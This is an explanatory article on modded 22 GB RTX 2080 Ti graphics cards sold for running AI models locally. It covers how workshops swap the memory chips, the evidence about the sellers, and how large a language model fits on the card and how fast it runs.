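# The $499 RTX 2080 Ti: old graphics cards resold for AI work and China's restricted access to AI chips

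## What went on sale for $499 in August 2026?

The GeForce RTX 2080 Ti is a gaming graphics card that the American chip company Nvidia launched in 2018. In early August 2026, an eBay seller in Hong Kong was offering old cards of this model for $499 each, with 22 GB of memory instead of the original 11 GB. A workshop had removed each card's memory chips and soldered on chips with twice the capacity, without Nvidia's approval. The seller was targeting people who want to run AI models on their own computers, where an eight-year-old card with plenty of memory can be more useful than a new one with little.

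*Modders are selling RTX 2080 Ti GPUs with 22GB VRAM on eBay*, Nasir's report for the hardware news site TweakTown, gives the fullest account of the offer. The seller promised a working "Turbo" card. Card makers use that name for models with a blower, a single fan that pulls in air from inside the computer and pushes it out through the back. Most gaming cards have two or three open fans, which are quieter but leave the hot air in the case. Blowers suit machines that hold several cards side by side, as AI servers do.

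Buyers could not choose the brand. Nvidia designs the chip, but partner companies build most of the cards, so a buyer might receive one from Gigabyte, MSI, Asus, Leadtek or another company. Notebookcheck's *The RTX 2080 Ti refuses to die as modded 22GB "turbo" cards* identifies the shop as Zhous Store and quotes it as saying of the brand, "it depends on what we have in hand."

The $499 price is slightly uncertain, because TechSpot, another hardware site, covered the same shop at about the same time and gave $529. The eBay seller may simply have changed the price. Four days after his first report, Nasir still put the 22 GB cards at around $500 in *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted*. Used card prices in general were rising, though, and by 21 September six weeks of tracking had found the increase reported in *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026).

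### Why AI users want a gaming card

A graphics card is a circuit board built around a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. Games need one because the computer has to work out the colours of millions of pixels dozens of times a second. AI models need one because a model consists of a huge collection of numbers, and getting an answer means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times, mostly in operations that can run side by side. The RTX 2080 Ti belongs to Nvidia's Turing generation, the first GeForce cards with tensor cores. These parts of the chip multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which is the main operation in AI models. Nasir gives the tensor cores as one reason a card this old is still useful for AI.

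The GPU works from memory on its own board, called VRAM, which holds things like surface textures in a game and the model in AI work. The GPU can read the model at full speed only if all of it fits in VRAM. Otherwise, the rest has to sit in the computer's ordinary memory, which the GPU reaches over a much slower connection, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Some programs won't load the model at all. Anyone choosing a card for AI at home therefore has to consider capacity before speed, and capacity is the only reason for the modification. Doubling the VRAM lets the card hold models too large for 11 GB, though the chip calculates no faster than it did in 2018.

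How much memory a user needs also depends on whether the job is training or inference. Training sets a model's numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against large amounts of text, images or other data. It takes far more memory than the model alone because the computer must also keep track of the adjustments, and companies train the largest models on many thousands of chips. Inference is running a finished model to get answers. A single card can do this if the model is small enough, and inference is the use Nasir has in mind for the 22 GB card. Fine-tuning falls between the two and is a short round of extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose.

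Companies buy AI accelerators, chips designed or sold for AI work in data centres, for large-scale training and inference. Nvidia's H200, for example, has several times the memory of the modified RTX 2080 Ti and fast links to other accelerators. Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 2080 Ti*, presents the card as a gaming GPU, and new memory chips do not change its processor. Some coverage moves from a shortage of accelerators to a sale of gaming cards without explaining the difference.

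### How good the evidence is

The seller's photographs show a Gigabyte blower card next to a box packed with finished units. A screenshot from GPU-Z, a free program that reads a card's specifications, shows 22,528 MB of memory, the correct figure for a 22 GB card. An unmodified RTX 2080 Ti would show 11,264 MB. The shop had a feedback score of 99.6%, and at least 38 buyers of this item had written that their cards worked as advertised. Nasir concluded from the amount of stock that this was a serious business and not a lone hobbyist.

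The 38 buyers make an outright scam unlikely, and they are better evidence than the photographs and screenshot. The seller chose those images, and the screenshot shows only one card at one moment. It would be much harder to arrange for dozens of separate customers to receive a card and get it running.

They are weaker evidence of how long the cards last. People usually leave eBay feedback within weeks of delivery, before a poor solder joint has had much time to fail, and the 99.6% covers everything the shop sells. In his article on the RTX 4080, a newer card that workshops modify in the same way, Nasir writes that buyers of such hardware get no factory warranty, no assurance that the memory chips will stay within specification, and no way to find out who did the soldering. He says it is "anyone's guess" how the cards hold up under sustained AI work.

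Total sales are unknown too. Many customers never leave a comment, so 38 is a minimum, and the true number could be slightly or many times higher. The reports on the listing also did not give the buyers' locations, which matter for any claim about who these cards are for.

In the autumn of 2026, the German magazine PC Games Hardware tested a 22 GB RTX 2080 Ti lent by one of its readers, according to TechSpot's *The 22GB GeForce RTX 2080 Ti mod is a fix* (2026). The card came from the Chinese marketplace Alibaba and ran AI workloads clearly faster than the 11 GB original, as 青山 (2026) reported in *魔改RTX2080Ti 22GB实测* for the Chinese games site 3DM. The test shows that the modification can work, but nothing connects that card with the Hong Kong shop, and one good card is little guide to how well others were modified.

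### In what sense the card "returned"

DonanımHaber's Turkish report *GeForce RTX 2080 Ti yapay zekâ için geliyor* ("GeForce RTX 2080 Ti is coming for AI") circulated on social media under a headline announcing that the card was back for $499. Readers could easily think Nvidia had started making it again, which was plausible in 2026 because Nvidia had revived another old model. Andreadis, in *GeForce RTX 3080 cards with 20GB of VRAM are being sold*, notes that the company officially brought back the 12 GB RTX 3060 and that shops were selling new ones for well over the original $329.

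The RTX 2080 Ti cards in the Hong Kong shop were old boards with new memory. Nvidia had not restarted production. When the model was new, partner companies' versions started at $999 and Nvidia's Founders Edition cost $1,199, according to 青山 (2026), in *千元捡漏昔日卡皇！玩家4000元拿下4块2080Ti*, an article about a Reddit user who had just bought four unmodified cards for $600 in total. (TechSpot mistakenly dates the launch to 2019.) The same article warns that many RTX 2080 Ti cards were later used for long periods to mine cryptocurrency around the clock, which wears out fans and ages memory chips. Someone buying a card of unspecified brand from a box cannot know whether it was one of those.

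The modified version was already on sale in February 2024, when a different eBay seller, customgpu_official of Palo Alto, California, was offering an RTX 2080 Ti with 22 GB of memory and a blower cooler, also for $499. T0@st wrote in *22 GB Modded GeForce RTX 2080 Ti Cards Listed on Ebay*, a report for the hardware site TechPowerUp, that the cards were MSI models and that workers in China were reportedly doing the upgrades. Four had sold by then and three were left.

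*NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti GPUs Are Being Equipped With 22 GB*, Zuhair's article for the site Wccftech, reproduced that seller's description, which was aimed at "deep learning students & startups". The seller offered almost as much memory as an RTX 3090, a 24 GB Nvidia card from 2020, for half the money. The seller said the card ran on Nvidia's ordinary driver software with no special installation, and claimed to have tested it with the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Llama 2. One test image of 512 by 768 pixels took 5.4 seconds. The seller also recommended the card for training and fine-tuning, more ambitious uses than the home inference Nasir described in 2026. Zuhair warned that cards modified this way often become unstable in the long run.

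The trade may have grown between the two listings, but the evidence is weak. Notebookcheck thinks it grew, and suggests that 2026 may be the first time anyone has upgraded the RTX 2080 Ti on an industrial scale. This is plausible, since the California seller asked customers to allow ten business days for the upgrade and testing, whereas the Hong Kong shop showed a box of finished cards. But photographs of stock are poor evidence of volume, and T0@st had also inferred a large inventory from the seller's photographs in 2024, when the listing had four sales. Those four sales and the 38 buyer reports are only loosely comparable because they were counted at different stages of two listings.

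The price of the ordinary 11 GB card had risen. In early 2024, a used one cost $300 to $400 on eBay, and a modified card with more memory cost $100 to $200 extra. By August 2026, 青山 put the price of an unmodified card at $450 to $600, and TechSpot put it at roughly $670. The Hong Kong shop was asking no more for its 22 GB card than many sellers were asking for an 11 GB one.

### How the press explained the sale

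DonanımHaber presented the card as a consequence of trade embargoes, which limit China's access to foreign AI accelerators and force AI developers there to look for other solutions. Notebookcheck called the modification a direct symptom of a memory shortage, which had pushed up the prices of most cards with more than 20 GB since the start of the year. TechSpot also cited the shortage, and included a group of buyers the others mostly left out, people who want to play games at 4K on a budget. Nasir attributed the demand to hobbyists who run models at home and cannot afford a newer card with as much memory.

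These explanations overlap less than they seem to, partly because they answer different questions. Nasir's hobbyists explain who buys the card, while Notebookcheck's shortage mainly explains why an old card looks attractive at this price this year. Nasir also discusses restrictions, but gives them a different role than DonanımHaber does. He traces this kind of modification to workshops in China, where US rules had effectively blocked cards such as the RTX 4090 and people had a reason to get more out of the hardware they could find. By his account, the restrictions helped create the practice, whoever buys the cards now.

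This evidence isn't enough to support DonanımHaber's version, which is about developers in China. The Hong Kong seller was asking for dollars on an international marketplace, while buyers in mainland China have their own second-hand markets. The graphics-card site VideoCardz found the 32 GB RTX 4080 cards that Nasir wrote about on one of these, Goofish, for more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,480) each. Andreadis reports 20 GB RTX 3080 cards on China's second-hand market for the equivalent of $445. A Hong Kong shop could also supply mainland customers, and some of the 38 satisfied buyers may have been Chinese developers.

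The 2024 listing offered the same modification at the same price about two years before the price rises that Notebookcheck describes, so the memory shortage doesn't seem to fully explain the trade. Those rises cannot have started it, although they may well have brought it more customers. Zuhair, writing in 2024, also attributed the California cards to a shortage, but he meant a shortage of AI GPUs.

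## How does a workshop double the card's memory?

The VRAM on an RTX 2080 Ti consists of eleven 1 GB chips around the GPU. Samsung makes a 2 GB chip of the same type, GDDR6, that fits in the same place. The workshop replaces all eleven chips with the larger ones, then moves a few tiny resistors so that the card starts up with the right settings for them. It keeps the original GPU and circuit board.

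### Eleven chips and 616 gigabytes a second

The RTX 2080 Ti's GPU is the TU102. A complete TU102 has twelve memory controllers, the circuits that write data to the memory chips and read it back, and each controller works over 32 data lines. On the RTX 2080 Ti, Nvidia switched off one controller and left one memory chip's place on the board empty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s Turing Architecture Explored*, an article from around the card's launch. The other eleven controllers have one memory chip each, which gives the card 352 data lines (11 × 32), or a 352-bit bus.

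This is why the modified card has 22 GB rather than 24. It also explains the 22,528 MB in the Hong Kong seller's GPU-Z screenshot, which is eleven times 2,048 MB.

Memory bandwidth depends on how many data lines there are and how fast each one runs. On this card each line carries 14 gigabits (Gbit) per second. With eight bits to a byte, that gives:

14 Gbit/s × 352 ÷ 8 = 616 GB/s

A 2 GB chip stores twice as much as a 1 GB chip but has the same 32 lines, so the modified card still reads at most 616 GB per second. At that speed, the GPU needs about 18 milliseconds to read 11 GB once and about 36 milliseconds to read 22 GB.

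Doubling the memory also leaves bandwidth unchanged on Nvidia's professional cards with the same GPU. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Turing-Powered Quadro RTX Family* lists equal bandwidth for the 24 GB Quadro RTX 6000 and the 48 GB Quadro RTX 8000. Nvidia's datasheet for the RTX 8000 gives 672 GB/s, which matches the same calculation with all twelve memory controllers working (14 × 384 ÷ 8).

Faster memory chips can raise the bandwidth, but only if someone also raises the speed at which the card runs them. TechPowerUp reported that when the modders at TecLab put faster memory on an RTX 2080 Ti, the card still ran it at the usual 14 Gbit/s. TecLab had to raise the speed manually and reached a maximum of 17.2 Gbit/s, for a total bandwidth of about 757 GB/s.

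### Why the GPU can use the larger chips

Nvidia had already paired the TU102 GPU with 2 GB memory chips. The Quadro RTX 8000 has 24 of them, two for each controller, on both sides of the board, for a total of 48 GB. Nvidia also sold the 24 GB Titan RTX to enthusiasts and researchers. It chose to give the gaming card 11 GB, although the GPU could always handle more.

Nvidia charged far more for extra memory than one modder paid for the chips, which leaves plenty of room for a workshop to make a living. The two Quadro cards launched at $6,300 and $10,000, and AnandTech describes them as nearly identical apart from the memory, so a buyer paid $3,700 for the additional 24 GB. The Russian modder VIK-on paid $200 on the Chinese shopping site AliExpress for the 2 GB Samsung chips he used to upgrade an RTX 2070, according to TechPowerUp. That card takes eight chips, so he got 16 GB.

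The card's board also makes the upgrade easier. The RTX 2080 Ti shares its board design with the Titan RTX, which has places for 24 memory chips, according to *Modder Upgrades A GeForce RTX 2080 Ti 11GB To 44GB Of VRAM* (Tyson, 2023). Upgrading other cards often requires a custom-made board, which adds cost and work.

A workshop could also fill the empty twelfth memory position, but it would need a different GPU. Tom's Hardware reported that in January 2026 a modder posted an RTX 2080 Ti board with a complete TU102 GPU from a Titan and 24 GB of memory on a 384-bit bus. That card was a one-off built to set benchmark records. The cards on eBay keep their original GPU, which has eleven working memory controllers.

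### Soldering, straps and testing

TechPowerUp describes the soldering in a closely related job, in which the modder Paulo Gomes and two colleagues doubled an RTX 2080's memory from 8 GB to 16 GB. After taking off the cooler, the technician heats each memory chip until the solder underneath melts, then lifts the chip away. A GDDR6 chip connects to metal pads on the board through a grid of tiny solder balls on its underside rather than legs at its edges, so a soldering iron can't reach the joints.

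The technician therefore cleans the pads so that no leftover solder connects two of them, and uses a stencil to put new solder balls in the right positions. The technician then places the 2 GB chip on top and applies heat again to melt the balls. This has to work for all eleven chips on an RTX 2080 Ti, and one poor joint can make the whole card unstable.

The workshop next sets the strap resistors, which select the memory settings used by the card's BIOS. The BIOS is a small program, stored on the card, that gets the hardware running before Windows or Linux loads. It contains settings for more than one kind of memory chip, and the selected settings must match the chips installed. Each resistor connects a line to either a high or a low voltage, like a two-position switch, but changing the position means unsoldering the resistor and attaching it somewhere else.

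On an RTX 2080 Ti, the code changes from low, low, low to high, high, low, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU repair service will upgrade the 11GB of VRAM*. The code differs between models. On the newer RTX 3070, it has five digits. VIK-on found by trial and error that 00000 selects Samsung's 1 GB chips and 00110 selects its 2 GB chips, according to HotHardware's *Watch This Gutsy GeForce RTX 3070 DIY Memory Upgrade To 16GB*.

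Modders use the resistors because they can't easily change the BIOS. VIK-on said that nobody can simply change it in an editor, and that even the companies that build Nvidia's cards need Nvidia's involvement to change it. The modification therefore works only if the BIOS already has settings for 2 GB chips, and the workshop has to buy chips that match those settings. The 2 GB chips are Samsung's in every report that names the maker.

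A comment quoted by the Chinese-language hardware site UNIKO's Hardware (2023) suggests that the BIOS of the 11 GB gaming card has settings for 22 GB because Nvidia generally leaves spare configurations in there. A leaked diagram of the RTX 2070, which listed Samsung chips of both sizes, also suggests this. The diagram gave VIK-on the idea for his first upgrade, though Tom's Hardware's *YouTuber Upgrades RTX 2070 to 16GB of VRAM* cautioned that it might not be real.

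Finished cards are better evidence than either. The technician who made the low-to-high change on the RTX 2080 Ti did not edit any software, although the headline of the Tom's Hardware report mentions a new BIOS. In the description that Zuhair reproduced, the California seller of 2024 also told customers they would not have to modify the BIOS.

After refitting the cooler, the workshop has to test the card under heavy load, because a card can start normally and still be faulty. DSOGaming reported that VIK-on's upgraded RTX 2070 showed up correctly in GPU-Z but crashed to a black screen under full load. Notebookcheck reports that shops upgrading cards in batches test them under load, but it doesn't say for how long or with what programs, so it's hard to know how much confidence the tests justify.

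### From VIK-on's unstable card to a mail-in service

VIK-on turned to the RTX 2080 Ti in May 2021. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti Graphics Cards Could Be Modded* describes how he started with a broken card that earlier repair attempts had made worse. He resoldered the GPU, repaired cut connections on the board and replaced missing parts. Then he set the straps for 22 GB.

His card still had 11 GB, however, rather than 22 GB. A chip shortage kept him from getting 2 GB chips, so he used 1 GB Samsung ones, TechSpot explained. The card started up, but it was unstable and the screen flickered, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #RTX 2080 Ti*.

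VIK-on had shown that the card would start with its straps set for the larger chips, but nobody had yet seen it store anything in a second 11 GB. Shilov therefore overstated the result in *Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti Can Be Modded to Support 22GB* when he wrote that VIK-on had proved the upgrade possible. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti Can Support 22 GB of GDDR6 Memory* attributed the instability to the missing chips, which makes sense because the card was set up to use memory that wasn't there. The instability is therefore not evidence against the upgrade.

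VIK-on's card is also a reason to be careful with the GPU-Z screenshot in the Hong Kong listing. If a card can start with straps set for 22 GB and only 11 GB on the board, the capacity shown in GPU-Z doesn't prove that the larger chips are present. A test that writes to all 22 GB and reads the data back would show whether they are.

In 2023 a modder known on Twitter as wxnod had 2 GB chips and soldered 24 of them to an RTX 2080 Ti, twelve on each side. The chips totaled 48 GB, but one of the card's memory controllers was switched off, so the card could use only 22 of them and reported 44 GB. Tyson writes that it worked in some applications but failed in others, including games and 3D benchmarks. He thought it probably needed another hardware check and some custom BIOS or driver work. Looking back on the card in 2026, Tom's Hardware credited wxnod with reaching the GPU's "true, full potential",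 which overstates the result because the card couldn't run games.

The 22 GB version is easier to build correctly because it needs chips on only one side of the board and uses settings that the BIOS already has. By February 2024 the California seller was taking orders for it.

The job probably became routine because workshops could get the chips. VIK-on already had a working strap setting in 2021 and lacked only the memory. The soldering skills were not rare. In April 2023, UNIKO's Hardware described a repair shop that had fixed an RTX 2080 Ti with three damaged memory chips. The shop had no 14 Gbit/s chips in stock, so it tried 16 Gbit/s ones, which worked. A shop that does this as an ordinary repair already has the tools to replace all eleven chips. Demand must also have mattered, because few people had a use for 22 GB on a gaming card before they could run image generators and language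 models at home.

By July 2026, owners could send their own cards to GPU Solutions, a repair shop in the United Arab Emirates that accepts customers from around the world. The shop was advertising memory upgrades for the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 3070, and had already published a video of the work on an Asus Strix RTX 2080 Ti. It accepts only cards with a compatible board layout. It also replaces the thermal pads and paste, which carry heat from the chips to the cooler, and supplies benchmark results to show that the finished card is stable.

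Its website didn't give a price. A Japanese repair shop was charging $282 for the same upgrade in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese repair shop sells GDDR6 VRAM upgrades for $25 per GB*.

### Where the chips and the old cards come from

The origin of the memory is clear for only a few cards. VIK-on bought his chips for the RTX 2070 on AliExpress, and Tyson describes those on wxnod's card as new Samsung modules. The Alibaba card PC Games Hardware tested also had Samsung chips, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *22 GB-os RTX 2080 Ti-t teszteltek a szakértők* (2026). But the maker's name doesn't show whether a chip is new or came off another graphics card.

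Notebookcheck says that workshops can take chips from dead RTX 3000 cards, and that retired cryptocurrency mining cards supply a "trove" of 2 GB chips. It names no workshop or supplier, so this is best read as a guess. The guess is wrong for the RTX 3070, which has 1 GB chips, and for the RTX 3080 and 3090, which use a different type of memory, GDDR6X. It is reasonable for cards such as the 12 GB RTX 3060, which has six 2 GB GDDR6 chips. Two dead 3060s would supply enough chips for one modified RTX 2080 Ti, with one left over.

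Replacement chips may not be plentiful. TweakTown described them as hard to source when Gomes's team doubled the memory of an RTX 2080 Super in August 2026. UNIKO's Hardware called memory chips cheap after the mining boom, but it was writing in 2023 about the 1 GB chips already on the card.

Even less is known about the old cards. TechPowerUp thought the ones on sale in 2024 might be refurbished and might have been used for mining, but it confirmed neither. The Hong Kong shop can't be paying what an ordinary customer would. TechSpot put the price of an unmodified card at about $670, and at that price the shop would lose money even without the cost of the memory chips.

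Cheaper cards exist; the Reddit user paid $600 for four. Workshops could also buy faulty ones. Because a workshop removes all the memory anyway, it can use a card whose memory has failed, provided that the GPU and the pads on the board are sound. Most other buyers would consider that card dead. Both VIK-on and the repair shop in 2023 repaired such cards. No report has traced the Hong Kong shop's stock to broken cards, mining farms or any other source.

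### Why the cards have blower coolers

An RTX 2080 Ti uses about 250 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Four in one computer give off about a kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater. When cards with open fans are packed together, they draw in air already warmed by the cards beside them, whereas blowers leave cooler air for the next card. The modified cards are also just two slots thick, so a builder can fit more of them side by side.

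Some of these coolers are original, including those on the MSI cards in the 2024 listing. Workshops add others. Nasir writes that some workshops in China strip cards down and resell them with blowers meant for AI servers. Someone who puts a single card in a home computer gains little from this design.

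## Which AI models fit in 22 GB, and how fast can they run?

One modified card can hold a language model with about 30 billion parameters if the user compresses it to between 4 and 5 bits per parameter. With well-chosen software, the card generates about 15 to 40 tokens per second, slowing down as the text gets longer. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so even 15 per second is faster than most people read. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about a hundred times larger and far too big for the card.

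### Model size

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training sets. The memory they need is easy to work out:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB. At 4.5 bits it takes 18 GB, which fits in 22 GB but not in 11 GB.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4.5 bits | Modified cards needed at 4.5 bits |
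|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4.5 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 15.2 GB | 1 |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 18 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 39.4 GB | 2 |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 67.5 GB | 3 |

The card has slightly more room than the table's units would imply. Memory makers count 1,024 MB to the gigabyte, so its 22 GB is 23.6 billion bytes, while the table gives model sizes in billions of bytes. But the memory has to hold other data besides the weights, and the 120-billion-parameter model would be a tight fit on three cards.

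### What quantization costs

Quantization stores each 16-bit weight less precisely, in fewer bits. In Q4_0, one of the simplest formats, the software divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores one 16-bit scale for each group. Each weight becomes a 4-bit whole number with 16 possible values, and multiplying that number by the scale gives roughly the original weight. Thirty-two 4-bit numbers and one 16-bit scale take 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

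Q4_0 is a format for llama.cpp, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. Mattheij (2026), in *Local Inference with LLMs*, says llama.cpp is probably one of the easiest ways to start. His company uses local models to proofread confidential reports that it can't send to an outside AI service, which is one reason to accept a compressed model.

Researchers often measure the damage with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Lower is better. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports a perplexity of 11.01 for a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama at 16 bits. Just above 4 bits, it was 11.27 with the better of two methods (2% higher) and 11.96 with the other (9% higher). Just above 3 bits, the figures were 12.51 and 15.20. Near 2 bits, the better method doubled the perplexity and the other raised it to 358,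 which means the model was useless.

Simpler formats can do worse than this. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) found that Q4_0 raised the perplexity of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model by more than 13%. Both models are much smaller than any that would need 22 GB, and larger models usually lose less quality.

Perplexity is also only a rough guide to how well a model will do a job. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) criticizes most earlier comparisons for looking at bit widths or methods in general rather than the specific files that llama.cpp users download.

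Still, answers get much worse below 4 bits, and the modified card's extra memory helps avoid that. An unmodified RTX 2080 Ti can fit a 27-billion-parameter model into its 11 GB at about 3 bits (10.5 GB), but that leaves almost no memory for text. With 22 GB, the same model fits at 4.5 or even 5 bits.

### The key-value cache

Text takes up memory too. When a model writes a token, its attention layers compare the current position with every earlier token. For each earlier token, an attention layer has computed a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries the information the layer takes from it. The program keeps all these keys and values in VRAM so that the GPU doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with each token the user types or the model writes:

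bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The formula includes a 2 because each token has both a key and a value. A head is one of several units in a layer that do this comparison in parallel, and the head dimension is how many numbers make up each key or value.

Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, is a good example of a current model in this range. It has 27 billion parameters and 64 layers. According to Qwen, only 16 of the layers use full attention, with 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 256. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, that gives:

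2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

At 4.5 bits the weights take 15.2 GB, which leaves 8.4 GB of the card's 23.6 GB. If the program's working memory and the part of the model that handles images need about 2 GB, the rest can hold the cache for roughly 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words, about the length of a novel. The model can handle up to 262,144 tokens without special settings, but a cache of that length would take 17.2 GB, more than the weights.

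A model's design strongly affects how much text fits in memory. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers keep a summary of fixed size, however long the text is. If all 64 used full attention, each token would take four times as much memory and only about 25,000 tokens would fit. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue on the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's website, lists a 26.4-billion-parameter model from November 2026 at 192 KB per token, three times Qwen's figure. But most of that model's layers use only the last 1,024 tokens, so a program that discards their older entries needs much less memory.

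DeepSeek's models save memory in another way. Each layer stores one compressed list of numbers per token, plus a small extra key for the token's position, instead of separate keys and values for every head. The cache's size therefore depends on the length of that list rather than the number of heads, according to the formula in *kv cache calculations*.

Users can quantize the cache as well. Storing it at 8 bits roughly doubles the text that fits.

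### Why bandwidth limits the speed

A language model writes one token at a time. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the GPU has to go through every layer each time. It can't keep the weights on the chip in between: the specifications in the University of Tübingen's *Rtx 2080 ti* include just 5.6 MB of on-chip cache, and the weights take 18 GB. So the GPU reads the entire model from VRAM again for each token, and the card's bandwidth of 616 GB per second sets a ceiling:

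616 GB/s ÷ 18 GB ≈ 34 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 64 billion operations for a 32-billion-parameter model. The tensor cores can do about 54 trillion operations a second at their peak, so the calculations for one token could take as little as 1 millisecond, while reading the weights takes 29. An old GPU can still be useful for this job because its tensor cores are idle most of the time, and faster ones would add little speed.

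Qwen3.8-27B has 15.2 GB of weights, which limits it to about 41 tokens per second at the start of a text. The GPU also has to read the cache, which adds 6.6 GB after 100,000 tokens and lowers the limit to 28.

When a model reads a prompt, the GPU can process hundreds of tokens together each time it reads a weight, so the tensor cores become the bottleneck. *Optimizing Token Generation in llama.cpp's CUDA Backend* likewise describes prompt processing as limited by calculation and text generation as limited by memory.

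### Measured speeds on a 22 GB card

No card reaches its ceiling. *GTX 1080 Ti for Local LLM* lists results from llama.cpp users, including 107 tokens per second for an RTX 2080 Ti. These users all tested a 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which takes about 3.8 GB. The RTX 2080 Ti's ceiling for that model is 162 tokens per second, so it reached about two thirds of it. At the same fraction of its ceiling, Qwen3.8-27B would run at about 27 tokens per second.

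*Qwen 3.6-27B language model on RTX 2080 Ti 22GiB*, one owner's guide to running the previous Qwen model at 4 bits per weight, has the most detailed measurements from a modified card. The owner compressed the cache heavily to fit 190,000 tokens and ran the screen from the processor's built-in graphics to leave the whole card free for the model.

| Input (tokens) | Reading speed (tokens/s) | Writing speed (tokens/s) | VRAM in use (MB) |
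|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 205 | 39 | 20,298 |
| 15,202 | 514 | 39 | 20,526 |
| 53,108 | 420 | 25 | 20,731 |
| 106,196 | 334 | 19 | 21,126 |
| 189,915 | 250 | 14.5 | 21,770 |

These results come from one person using one card. Another entry in the guide lists memory use of 29,296 MB, which must be a typo because the card has only 22,528 MB. The other numbers are believable, and they show that the card can hold a 27-billion-parameter model and a very long text together, with under 1 GB to spare at the end.

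The writing speeds depend on multi-token prediction. An extra part of the model drafts the next few tokens with little computation, up to three here, and the full model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. One reading of the weights can therefore produce several tokens, which uses the idle tensor cores and can take a card past the simple ceiling.

Without it, the same card was much slower. After an input of 30,667 tokens, the card wrote 14.3 tokens per second, compared with a ceiling of about 45. After an input of 159,283 tokens, it wrote 4.4 tokens per second. Multi-token prediction raised these speeds to 29.2 and 15.3 tokens per second.

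Memory bandwidth can't explain the fall from 14.3 to 4.4 tokens per second. If this model has the same attention layers as its successor, the longer text would make the GPU read an extra 8.4 GB for each token even with an uncompressed cache, which would take about 14 milliseconds. The actual increase was 157 milliseconds per token. Compressing the cache gave the owner room for more text, but it is also a more likely cause of the slowdown, since the GPU has to unpack the cache again for every token.

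Long inputs also delay the first word of the answer. With multi-token prediction on, the card took about a minute to read 30,667 tokens and almost ten minutes to read 159,283. Such waits may be fine for summarizing a book overnight but would be tedious in a conversation.

All of this is still far better than running a model that doesn't fit. The Autodidacts describes trying to run Qwen3.8-27B on a computer with a 16 GB card. A 5-bit version takes around 19 GB, which would fit on a 22 GB card, but here part of it had to be kept in ordinary memory, and it produced about 1.5 tokens per second. It took 36 hours to produce a script, which didn't work the first time. The writer got the best results from a 3-bit version with a heavily compressed cache.

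### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into blocks called experts, and a small part of the model selects a few of them to use for each token. All the experts must still be in memory because the next token may need different ones, so these models take up as much VRAM as dense models of the same size but need far less bandwidth.

Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026) is about Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, which came out in early December 2026. The name means that the model has 35 billion parameters in total, with about 3 billion active for each token. At 4.5 bits the model takes 19.7 GB, which just fits on the modified card and leaves less than 4 GB for everything else. The card has to read only about 1.7 GB for each token, so its theoretical maximum speed is 365 tokens per second.

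Real speeds are well below that because other work, such as selecting experts and running many small calculations, takes up most of the time. *Benchmarking Qwen 3.6 35B MoE (3B active) on an RTX 3090* (2026) reports just over 120 tokens per second for an earlier model of the same dimensions, on a card with about one and a half times the bandwidth of an RTX 2080 Ti. Scaling by bandwidth suggests a rough estimate of 80 tokens per second on the 2080 Ti without drafting, about twice the best speed in the 27-billion-parameter test.

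The trade-off is that a dense model, which applies all of its 27 billion parameters to each token, usually gives better answers than a mixture-of-experts model of similar total size. Someone with 22 GB can choose between the two, unlike someone with 11 GB.

### Splitting a model across two or four cards

The blower cards fit side by side, so an owner can also put several in one computer and split a model among them. There are two common ways to split the model.

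The simpler way is to give each card some of the layers. With two cards, the first runs layers 1 to 32 of a 64-layer model and sends its result to the second, which runs the rest. For Qwen3.8-27B, that result is a list of 5,120 numbers, or about 10 KB per token, so a slow connection is enough. *Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a user who ran a 120-billion-parameter model on mismatched graphics cards with 72 GB in total. One card was connected through the narrowest kind of PCIe slot, which has a single data lane, and that connection was busy only 10% of the time.

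Splitting a model by layers across two cards adds memory but not speed, at least for a single user, because each card waits while the other works. A dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits would fit on two modified cards and could generate at most about 16 tokens per second. On a single 24 GB card, part of the model has to go in ordinary memory, and the calculator in *llm tokens per second benchmarks* estimates about 1 token per second.

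The other way is tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices so that all the cards work on the same layer at once. Each card reads only its own share of the weights, so two cards have twice the usable bandwidth. But the cards have to combine their results at every layer, which adds a delay each time. In *[求助]What is Impact on Inferencing Speed with Tensor Parallel*, a user of vLLM, another program for running models, got 40 tokens per second from a 32-billion-parameter model on one RTX 3090 and about 56 on two, a gain of about 40%.

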